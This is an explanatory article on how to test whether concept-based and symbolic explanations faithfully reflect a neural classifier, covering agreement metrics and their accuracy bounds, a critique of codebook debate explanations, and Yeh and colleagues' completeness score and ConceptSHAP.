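# Testing whether concept-based and symbolic explanations are faithful to a neural classifier, and how many symbols they need

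## Classifiers, symbols and the meaning of faithfulness

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decisions depend on a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by looking directly at those weights. A symbolic explanation restates what the network does in a limited set of discrete units, which may be named concepts, entries in a codebook, or the conditions in an IF–THEN rule. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes. Anyone who relies on such an explanation needs a way to test its faithfulness and some idea of how many symbols a good explanation requires.

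In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and grouped them by the stage at which they introduce symbols. Seventy-nine studies extract symbols from a finished network, 71 inject symbolic knowledge such as logical constraints during training, and 123 build symbolic computation into the network itself. Extraction is the main concern here, and the review sets three conditions for it: the procedure leaves the network unchanged, it returns a symbolic object whose predictions approximate the network's, and that object has an explicit meaning that a person can interpret. Rules, decision trees, short programs and paths through a knowledge graph all qualify.

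### Notation

A classifier f can be split at one of its layers into a feature extractor h and a head g. The feature extractor turns an input x into an activation a, which is a list of numbers. The head turns a into one score per class, so f(x) = g(h(x)), and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | an input and its true label |
| a = h(x) | the activation: p numbers that the feature extractor produces |
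| f(x) = g(a) | the classifier's scores, one per class |
| k | the number of symbols in the vocabulary |
| v₁ … vₖ | the vectors that represent the symbols, collected as the columns of a matrix V |
| u(x) | the k symbol scores of x: how strongly each symbol is present |
| α | concept importance: the weight of a symbol for a class |
| E(x) | the explanation of x, usually u(x) together with the weights α |
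| s | the surrogate, which turns E(x) back into class scores |

For n inputs, A is the matrix with their activations as rows, and U is the matrix with their symbol scores as rows.

The choice of layer limits what an explanation can cover. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, follow earlier work and split the network just before its last layer, so g is a single linear step that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. Even a perfect explanation of g leaves h, which is nearly all of the network, unexplained.

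### Ways of obtaining symbols

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that takes an activation and returns one number, which is positive when the concept is active. This definition fits most of these methods, which differ in how they find the function.

**Labelled concept directions** start from a concept that a person has chosen. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one method. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through h, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept's direction v is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search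 engine were enough. The method can use concepts that are not among the network's own classes, but the vocabulary contains only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Kumar and Ahuja count this as a threat to faithfulness, since the network may depend on something that is not in the vocabulary.

**Clustering** does not need the labels. The best-known version, Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE), cuts the images of one class into segments and groups their activations with the k-means algorithm. Each cluster centre becomes a symbol. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ACE and several other methods all look for matrices U and V that bring UVᵀ as close as possible to A, but place different restrictions on U and V. K-means requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.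 Every activation therefore gets exactly one symbol, so a patch that shows both a wheel and a window has to count as one or the other.

**Non-negative matrix factorisation** (NMF) allows several symbols at once but no negative numbers in U and V, so each activation is a sum of parts. Principal component analysis (PCA) is less restrictive and requires only that the directions be at right angles to one another. Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means in 2023 on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the network ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They also scored how much the symbols change between subsets of the data, and here PCA was the least stable at 0.38, followed by NMF at 0.14 and k-means at 0.08. NMF looks like a sensible compromise on those figures, but they concern the activations,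 not the class scores. When Kumar and Ahuja later checked the class scores, two NMF-based methods reproduced them poorly. NMF also needs non-negative activations, which rules out networks such as vision transformers.

**Vector quantisation** replaces each activation with the nearest entry in a codebook. In an image network, h can produce one activation for each position in the image, so the image becomes a grid of symbols. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023) keeps a separate codebook for each class and uses the one for the class being explained. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes quantisation as a more scalable replacement for clustering and tests it on a text classifier. The training objective matters because a codebook trained only to approximate the activations can give two of them the same symbol even when a small difference between them decides the class.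 *ProtoQuant* (2026) learns its codebook on a frozen network by reducing the squared distance between activations and their nearest entries. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) also trains a small classifier on the symbols to predict the original network's output class.

**Sparse autoencoders** use a small network to compute symbol scores, most of which are kept at zero, and a linear step to rebuild the activation from them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents a learned encoder with linear reconstruction as a general scheme that includes PCA and k-means as special cases. The dictionary can hold more symbols than the activation has dimensions, which suits networks where one neuron contributes to several concepts and is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

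**Rules over thresholded units** turn scores into true-or-false statements and combine them. A toy rule from Stan and colleagues is IF age > 60 AND smoker = yes THEN risk = high. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) applies a similar method to a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named attributes of a bird in a photograph before it predicts the species. The audit gives each species a code of zeros and ones based on human annotations. It then turns every predicted attribute score above zero into a one, and the rest into zeros, and picks the species whose code differs from the result in the fewest places. A person could carry out this surrogate by hand, but it gives a barely detected attribute and an obvious one the same symbol.

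### Faithfulness, plausibility, accuracy and readability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that many papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the prediction. Accuracy, which is distinct from both qualities, is the share of inputs on which a prediction matches the true label. Li and colleagues use "readability" to mean the extent to which a person can understand a concept.

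An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much these can differ. They wrote a caption into each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In the version with no wrong captions, a network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested the network on photographs without captions. It relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs.

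Suppose someone explains the cab decisions with a single symbol, the word "cab" at the bottom. The explanation is readable, and most people would find it plausible. It even gives the right class for every captioned photograph. But it is unfaithful, and testing it only on captioned photographs would never reveal that.

Human judgement does not help much with this. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

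The same paper contains the reverse case, an explanation that looks wrong but is informative. A network that graded diabetic eye disease gave weight to a type of aneurysm when it assigned the mild grade, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The explanation was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. Adjusting it to match doctors' expectations would have hidden this fault.

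Accuracy is also a misleading measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use true labels, because an explanation has to cover the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. If the classifier calls a cucumber a cab, a surrogate that answers "cucumber" is more accurate but less faithful. A surrogate with high accuracy may therefore just be a good second classifier. This supports Stan and colleagues' advice to report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

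Readability and faithfulness often conflict. As Kumar and Ahuja point out, the most faithful explanation of a network is the network itself, which explains nothing to a reader. Putting an explanation into symbols does not guarantee that people will understand it. Stan and colleagues stress that comprehension depends on the size of a rule set, its logical form and the names of its parts. They also describe an experiment with 3,800 participants in which seeing a transparent model made people worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

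### No record of the true explanation

Faithfulness is hard to test mainly because nobody has a record of the true explanation to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot supply one, since a person who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. Measuring whether explanations help users does not test faithfulness either. In an example of theirs, a system highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

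Every test is therefore a stand-in, and each one rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This justifies comparing the outputs of a surrogate and a classifier.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This justifies checking that explanations stay stable under small changes.
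- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This justifies deleting parts and watching the output.

The captioned photographs provide counterexamples to two of these. A network that uses only the captions and one that uses only the pictures give identical answers as long as every caption is right. And if a network can use either source, deleting one may not change its answers, even though both contribute.

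Formal definitions have the same problem. Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness through the distance d(f(x), s(E(x))) between the classifier's scores and the surrogate's, summed over all inputs. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces f everywhere. The definition doesn't specify d or s, and a different choice of either can change the result. Li and colleagues instead perturb the activation along a concept and measure how much the output changes. Their measure tests whether a single symbol matters to the output, while Kumar and Ahuja's tests whether all the symbols together are enough to reproduce it. A concept can therefore score well on Li and colleagues' measure even when the explanation it belongs to scores badly on Kumar and Ahuja's.

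There may not be one correct set of symbols. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can find very different concepts, and they give a small example of how this can happen in principle. Suppose an activation is 0 or 1 equally often. In one account, two equally common concepts each produce their own value. In another, concept A is present three quarters of the time and yields 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while concept B is present the rest of the time and always yields 1. Both accounts predict 0 half the time, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. But when the activation is 1, the concept is certain under the first account, while A and B are equally likely under the second. No number of activations could show which account is right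 without further assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and finding one such input proves little. It is more useful to report how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of input.

### Why the number of symbols matters

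An explanation with too few symbols cannot represent the classifier's computation. If the surrogate receives exactly one of k codebook entries for each input and no other information, it can produce at most k different outputs, so when k is smaller than the number of classes, it can never predict some of them. At the opposite extreme, a codebook with one entry for every training image would reproduce the classifier on those images but amount to a lookup table. Stan and colleagues find the same trade-off in rule extraction, where compact rule sets miss edge cases and larger ones become unreadable. The trade-off is worst for images, where the extracted rules either become numerous or cover only a small neighbourhood of inputs. Their review cites the old psychological estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which is far below the size of most codebooks.

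"Number of symbols" can also refer to three different counts. The first is the vocabulary size k, the number of symbols available. The second is the number that occur in one input, which may be much smaller than k. K-means always uses one symbol per input, while a sparse autoencoder may use a handful from a long dictionary. The third is the number used across all inputs, which may also be smaller than k because some codebook entries may never be the nearest to anything. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* includes a step to revive these dead entries. Understanding a single decision requires reading only the symbols that occur in it, while understanding the whole classifier requires learning every symbol in use.

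## Comparing the explanation's predictions with the classifier's

The simplest test of a symbolic explanation is to use it to make predictions. An analyst runs the classifier and the surrogate on the same inputs and counts how often they choose the same class. For n inputs, the top-class agreement, or agreement for short, is

agreement = (number of inputs x for which f(x) and s(E(x)) have the same top class) / n

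This comparison does not use the true labels. The inputs should not be ones used to fit the surrogate, because otherwise a lookup table of the training images would score 100%.

Papers use several names for this agreement, and some of those names also mean other things. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls it fidelity. That paper studies knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", and a surrogate is in effect a student. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) calls agreement "faithfulness" and uses "completeness" for accuracy against the true labels. By 2025, Kori and Toni were using "completeness" for agreement.

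Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, define "fidelity" as a difference in accuracy rather than as agreement with the original classifier. They turn a layer's activations back into images and train a new classifier on those images. Fidelity is this classifier's accuracy minus that of a classifier trained on images from an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. For one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the accuracies were 0.43 and 0.37, which suggests that the layer keeps information useful for the task. But they did not compare the new classifier's answers with the original's, so the two classifiers could have made quite different mistakes.

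### Matching the class or matching the scores

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.51 for cab, 0.48 for zebra and 0.01 for cucumber. A surrogate that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 agrees on the top class, but anyone who relied on it would not learn that zebra was a close second. Agreement on the top class guarantees very little about the other scores, but error measures that cover every class can detect the difference. Those measures can miss a disagreement about the top class, because only an exact match of all the scores, not a close one, guarantees that the top class is the same. For example, a surrogate that gives 0.49 for cab and 0.50 for zebra has nearly the right scores but picks the wrong class.

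Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, distinguish three definitions of what an explanation has to match:

- **Most faithful:** all the class scores, on every possible image.
- **Somewhat faithful:** all the class scores, on a "probe set" of images that people have labelled with concepts.
- **Least faithful:** only the predicted class, on the probe set.

Nobody can minimise an error over every possible image, so they tested only the two weaker definitions. Their classifier, a ResNet-18, recognises scenes such as bedrooms and highways. They explained it at three levels of detail: indoor versus outdoor, 16 groups of scenes, and 20 individual scenes. The surrogate used 16 concepts for the indoor–outdoor version and 32 for the others, and predicted each class score as a weighted sum of concept values. These values were continuous scores computed from the activations, probabilities, or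 yes-or-no labels from human annotators. The table gives the average distance between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's on test images, where lower is better.

| Classes | Concept values | Surrogate trained on all scores | Surrogate trained on predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | continuous | 0.93 | 15.08 |
| Indoor or outdoor | yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 |
| 16 groups | continuous | 1.26 | 9.81 |
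| 16 groups | yes or no | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| 20 scenes | continuous | 2.20 | 23.80 |
| 20 scenes | yes or no | 4.12 | 60.43 |

Surrogates trained only on the predicted class had much larger errors in their scores, though some of that gap may only reflect the scale of the scores. The distances must be between raw scores, because two lists of probabilities can never be more than about 1.4 apart. Multiplying all of a surrogate's raw scores by ten changes the distance but none of its predictions, so the figures don't show that the surrogates in the last column chose the wrong class more often.

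Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand, since people find yes-or-no concepts easier than continuous ones. The surrogates trained on all scores support this at every level of detail, but among those trained on the predicted class, the indoor–outdoor pair shows the opposite.

### How far accuracy limits agreement

Some papers report only the surrogate's accuracy, which does not determine how often the surrogate agrees with the classifier, even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 inputs. Each makes 10 mistakes, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 80 inputs. Agreement is exactly 80% if their mistakes never fall on the same input, and 100% if they misclassify the same 10 inputs and pick the same wrong classes.

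Let p be the classifier's accuracy and q the surrogate's. The classifier is wrong on a share 1 − p of the inputs and the surrogate on 1 − q, so both are right on at least 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) = p + q − 1. Agreement is therefore at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. The more accurate of the two must be right, and the other wrong, on at least a share |p − q| of the inputs. They disagree on all of those, so agreement can't exceed 1 − |p − q|.

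*Beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the same upper limit for a slightly different quantity, the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. This equals agreement when there are two classes, but with more classes both can be wrong and still disagree. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) isolates the share that both get right, which lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two accuracies. In the example that is 80% to 90%, and any further agreement has to come from inputs on which both give the same wrong answer.

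Because of these bounds, unrelated models can look alike. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The second must agree with the third on at least 70% of inputs despite having learned nothing from it, while the first can agree with the third on at most 60%.

One correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models with 90% accuracy make mistakes independently, both are right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% in all. Cohen's kappa, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) defines it, is

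κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share on which both are right or both are wrong. An observed share of 90% gives κ = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is a good deal less impressive than 90%. Kappa still depends on accuracy. If the accuracies differ by d, it can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), so a difference of 20 percentage points limits it to about 0.62. And *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both models are perfect, because there are no mistakes to compare.

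Accuracy and agreement can also move in opposite directions. When Stanton and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a teacher with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, adding synthetic training images made the student agree more with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher, on tasks including mathematical and commonsense reasoning.

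### Mistakes, common classes and other baselines

When the classifier is right, any surrogate that gives the correct answer also agrees with it. Their predictions therefore have to be compared on inputs the classifier gets wrong to tell whether the surrogate imitates the classifier or is simply good at the task.

Overall agreement doesn't show whether a surrogate reproduces the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. A surrogate that matches it on 860 of those 900 and on 40 of its 100 mistakes has 90% agreement. So does a list of the true labels, which matches all 900 correct answers and none of the mistakes. Reporting agreement on the mistakes separately distinguishes the two, giving 40% for the surrogate and 0% for the list. This measure is less precise for accurate classifiers because they make few mistakes. At 96% accuracy, there are only 40 mistakes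 in 1,000 inputs, and an agreement of 50% on those 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the classifier can differ only on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier with 98% accuracy, the two scores can't be more than 2 points apart, however faithful the surrogate is. Kori and colleagues overlooked this in 2022 when they took a gap of only about 5% between the scores, seen when the classifier performed well, as evidence of faithfulness. Some of their reported gaps are also larger than is possible. For one network with an accuracy of 0.98 on handwritten digits, the surrogate's scores are 0.73 and 0.83, so they were probably calculated from different sets of predictions.

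Common classes cause a similar problem. If a classifier puts 85% of inputs in one class, a surrogate that always predicts that class has 85% agreement and explains nothing. The baseline to report is the share of inputs that receive the classifier's most common prediction, which may differ from the most common true label. Agreement within each predicted class can also reveal the problem, because the constant surrogate would score 100% on one class and zero on the rest. The same baseline applies to rule sets, where a default rule often covers the most common class.

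Stanton and colleagues use a stricter control, in which they train a second student by the same procedure on the outputs of an independent teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees as often as the first student does, both students agree with the first teacher because they are good at the task. To apply this control to a symbolic explanation, one would build a codebook and surrogate from a second classifier with similar accuracy and compare the surrogate's predictions with the first classifier's.

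Low agreement may result from difficulty training the surrogate rather than from the symbols. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement when they used plenty of extra data to distil a small digit recogniser (the teacher) into a student network of the same design. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, agreement was far lower, although the student could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly. Making students larger hardly helped. The main problem was optimisation, since students failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between networks of the same design always fell short of 100%. An analyst can check for this problem by training the same kind of surrogate on the original activations. If that surrogate also agrees poorly with the classifier, a larger codebook is unlikely to help.

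### Debates over codebook entries

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni use agreement to test explanations built from codebooks. They present each explanation as a debate between two small networks, which they call agents. The method (FAX for short) works as follows:

1. Each class has its own codebook, and all the codebooks are the same size. The method quantises an image's activations with the codebook of the class that the classifier predicts.
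2. A surrogate learns to predict the classifier's chosen class from these entries. Its training objective has one term for the quantisation and one for matching that class. It ignores the classifier's other scores, as in the weakest of Ramaswamy and colleagues' definitions.
3. One agent argues for the predicted class and the other for the runner-up. They take turns to put forward a codebook entry as an argument. An agent treats its opponent's entry as support for the decision if the entry raises its own confidence in that decision, and as an attack if it lowers it.
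4. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new entries add little to the earlier ones.

The paper measures faithfulness in two ways. "Correctness" is the surrogate's accuracy, the share of images on which its answer matches the true label. "Completeness" is the surrogate's agreement with the classifier, the share of images on which both give the same answer.

Kori, Rago and Toni tested two network designs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, on photographs of animal faces (AFHQ) and human faces (FFHQ). They trained one version of each network normally, trained another with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and left a third untrained with random weights. The last column below gives the upper bound 1 − |p − q|, calculated from their figures.

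| Network and data | Training | Classifier accuracy | Correctness | Completeness | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, AFHQ | normal | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| DenseNet, AFHQ | switched labels | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet, AFHQ | none | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet, FFHQ | normal | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet, FFHQ | switched labels | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
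| DenseNet, FFHQ | none | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ResNet, AFHQ | normal | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ResNet, AFHQ | switched labels | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| ResNet, AFHQ | none | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| ResNet, FFHQ | normal | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet, FFHQ | switched labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, FFHQ | none | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The surrogate receives different inputs for the two measures. For correctness, it receives the codebook entries for the image, while for completeness it receives entries that correspond to the agents' internal states at the end of the debate. This is why completeness in eight of the twelve rows is higher than it could be if both measures described the same predictions. The completeness of 0.99 in the first row therefore describes predictions made from the agents' final states. Using the image's own symbols,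 the surrogate could have matched the classifier in that row on at most 82% of images.

The debate improves agreement surprisingly much, given that the agents can only argue with codebook entries. This is possibly because the classifier's prediction determines which codebook the method uses and which two agents take part. A surrogate could learn to recognise which codebook an entry came from and name the class from that alone, without using anything else about the image. It can't have relied on this entirely when it worked from the image's own entries, because its correctness on AFHQ would then have been 0.96, the same as the classifier's accuracy. But the debate states could still reveal the codebook. Replacing every entry with a random one from the same codebook would help to test this. If agreement barely fell, the particular symbols would not be responsible for it.

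The result for the untrained DenseNet on FFHQ, a correctness of 0.53 and a completeness of 0.97, is also hard to interpret. A faithful surrogate should reproduce what a network computes even if the network is untrained, so high agreement isn't a fault in itself. But an untrained network may give nearly every image the same class, and a surrogate that always predicted that class would then do almost as well. The paper gives no majority-class baseline that would rule this out.

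The debates also look less decisive to a reader than the completeness scores suggest. For the normally trained DenseNet on AFHQ, the two agents ended in agreement on only 24% of images, and the opponent switched to the proponent's initial class on 27%. Across all twelve networks, the agreement rate ranged from 9% to 90% and the switching rate from 16% to 77%. The surrogate can extract the classifier's answer from the agents' internal states even when the agents don't reach agreement.

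### Is the comparison with heatmaps fair?

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* compares FAX with four methods that mark the important parts of an image: GradCAM, DeepLIFT, a variant of SHAP, and LIME. On AFHQ with the normally trained DenseNet, the four methods had completeness scores between 0.54 and 0.70, while FAX scored 0.99. On FFHQ, they scored between 0.59 and 0.74, while FAX scored 0.96.

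This comparison favours FAX because only its surrogate was trained to reproduce the classifier's answers. A heatmap doesn't predict a class, so getting a prediction from it requires an extra step, which the paper doesn't explain. One option would be to hide the unmarked parts of the image and run the classifier on the rest. But partly hidden photographs differ from those the classifier was trained on, so a low score might result from the masking rather than a bad heatmap.

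The correctness scores for the same AFHQ network are much closer, at 0.78 for FAX and 0.75 for GradCAM. On the untrained FFHQ network, three of the four heatmap methods scored slightly higher than FAX. A fairer test would train a surrogate of the same size on the regions each heatmap marks, again with the classifier's predictions as the target. Comparing FAX with a single codebook shared by all classes would also be useful, because a shared codebook would not reveal the prediction in advance.

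Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, two of whom also co-authored FAX, are less confident about this approach. In a later paper, *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025), they write that the earlier debate methods relied on surrogates that reason over quantised features, which limited their faithfulness. They instead propose a new classifier whose agents choose objects in the image and base the prediction only on those. This removes the need for a surrogate, but it can't explain an existing classifier.

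### Equal outputs, different reasons

Even genuine agreement of 100% would not prove that a surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the classifier. In the example of the captioned photographs of cabs and zebras, a network that uses only the captions and one that uses only the pictures agree whenever every caption is right.

Testing on photographs without captions would distinguish those two networks, which is a good reason to use test sets in which the concepts don't always occur together. But no test set covers every combination of concepts, and even agreement on every possible input wouldn't show that an explanation describes how the network works. For example, one program can tell whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, and another by dividing it by two. They always give the same answer, but a description of one would be a false account of how the other works.

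The concepts in an explanation can depend strongly on which of the classifier's outputs the surrogate has to match. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts in different explanations of the same scene classifier, and two explanations typically shared only one or two of the ten. For "bedroom", the top three were bed, building and pillow when the surrogate learned from all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it learned from the predicted class. These explanations did not reproduce the classifier equally well, so they are only limited evidence that surrogates with the same outputs can rely on different concepts.

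Comparing predictions is therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If a well-trained surrogate often disagrees with the classifier, its symbols probably leave out information that the classifier uses. The explanation may still name the wrong concepts even when the two agree. Testing for this requires changing a concept in the input and checking whether the classifier responds as the explanation predicts.

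## Rebuilding the classifier's output from the symbols

An agreement figure depends on the choice of surrogate as well as on the symbols. One option is to reuse the classifier's original head g. An analyst computes the symbol scores u(x), rebuilds an approximation â of the activation a from these scores alone, and passes â through g. If g(â) matches g(a), the symbols retain the information the head uses. Researchers have rebuilt the activation in several ways and disagree about what should count as a match. A more recent approach skips the rebuilding and computes the class scores directly from the symbols.

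### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that trains a small network to do the rebuilding. It works as follows:

1. Divide the activation into parts, one for each position in the image or each short stretch of text. Take the inner product of every part with each of the k concept vectors.
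2. Set values below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent. Rescale the scores of each part to length one.
3. Train a map m that turns these scores back into a full activation. Yeh and colleagues used two layers with 500 hidden units. The head g stays fixed.
4. Measure the accuracy of g(m(u(x))) and compare it with the classifier's accuracy.

The completeness score of a set of concepts is

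η = (best accuracy of g(m(u(x))) over all maps m − a_r) / (accuracy of f(x) − a_r)

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is right on 90% of inputs, and the rebuilt version on 74%. The completeness score is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. This is a different quantity from the "completeness" that Kori, Rago and Toni report for their debates, which is agreement with the classifier.

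*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users can calculate the score after labelling some concepts, then label more if it is too low.

However, a low completeness score does not show that the concepts are irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. It answers "yes" if an odd number of features are present. If each feature is one concept, completeness is 1 with all the concepts and 0 with all but one. The missing feature is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so no map from the other concepts can beat guessing. If the concepts are added one at a time, completeness therefore stays at 0 until the last one is included.

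A high score can also be misleading, because the formula measures accuracy against the true labels rather than agreement with the original classifier. Yeh and colleagues describe the aim as recovering the model's prediction, but reproducing the original's mistakes does not raise the score, and correcting them can raise it above 1. In the ten-class example, a rebuilt classifier with 94% accuracy would have a completeness of 1.05 while disagreeing with the original on at least 4% of inputs.

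Yeh and colleagues keep the head g partly so that the score reflects the classifier's own parameters, but it does so less than one might expect. If g assigns at least one activation to each class, a flexible enough map can do the classifying itself. It computes a class from the symbol scores and outputs an activation that g assigns to that class. The best accuracy over all maps is therefore the best that any function of the symbol scores could reach, whatever the weights in g. The ideal score thus measures how well the labels can be predicted from the symbol scores. A map with 500 hidden units is less flexible, but this only makes the result also depend on how well the map trains.

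### What counts as a few concepts

Yeh and colleagues tested the score on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two of them contained negative phrases such as "wasting my time", and the other two contained mostly positive ones.

The vocabulary had only four concepts, but the map received four scores for every ten-word stretch of a review. Scores multiply in the same way for images. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a layer of the network VGG-16 has 49 positions, so ten concepts would give the map 490 numbers. The completeness score is therefore a poor indication of how many symbols a person would have to read to follow one decision.

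The number of classes also matters, because a decision between two classes at a final linear layer depends on a single direction, the difference between their weight vectors. A concept with exactly that direction would have perfect completeness even if nobody could interpret it. *CEBaB* (2022) applied the score to text classifiers with four labelled concepts (ambiance, food, service and noise), using the same kind of map, but here the map received only four numbers per text. Completeness was above 0.9 for every model. The four directions evidently carry most of the information needed for the task, but this doesn't establish that the "service" direction responds only to service.

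Whether a direction matches its name depends on the labels used to learn it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that errors in substitute labels do no harm to the directions learned from them, as long as the errors are not systematically correlated with the features the network has learned. A completeness score cannot check this condition because it does not use the concepts' names.

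Yeh and colleagues' method found 70 concepts in photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and 53 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. The high scores are partly a result of the training objective, because the method trains the concept vectors and the map together to maximise recovered accuracy. When they removed this objective, completeness was much lower.

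They also tested whether the method finds the right concepts when these are known in advance. They generated images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels, and asked people to name the shape that each discovered concept represented. People identified all five relevant shapes from the new method's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. This is better evidence than the completeness score that the method found the right concepts, although the labels were simple functions of the shapes and only eight people judged each method.

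### Dividing the score among concepts

A completeness score belongs to a whole set of concepts. To divide it among them, Yeh and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Their version, ConceptSHAP, gives concept i the importance

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ η(S with i added) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts. This is the average gain in completeness from adding concept i when the concepts arrive in random order. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

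- The importances add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Two concepts that always contribute equally have equal importance.
- A concept that never changes the score has an importance of zero.
- If the completeness score is a weighted sum of two other scores, so is each importance.

In the XOR example, a concept raises completeness only if it is added last, which happens in one of every k orders, so each concept gets a score of 1/k. This is more sensible than scoring each concept on its own, which would give them all zero.

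Calculating the values exactly requires the completeness of all 2ᵏ subsets. There are 16 subsets for the film reviews but about 9 × 10¹⁵ for the 53 animal concepts, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression. The estimates for the film reviews are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 instead of the 0.97 that the first condition requires, possibly because of the estimation.

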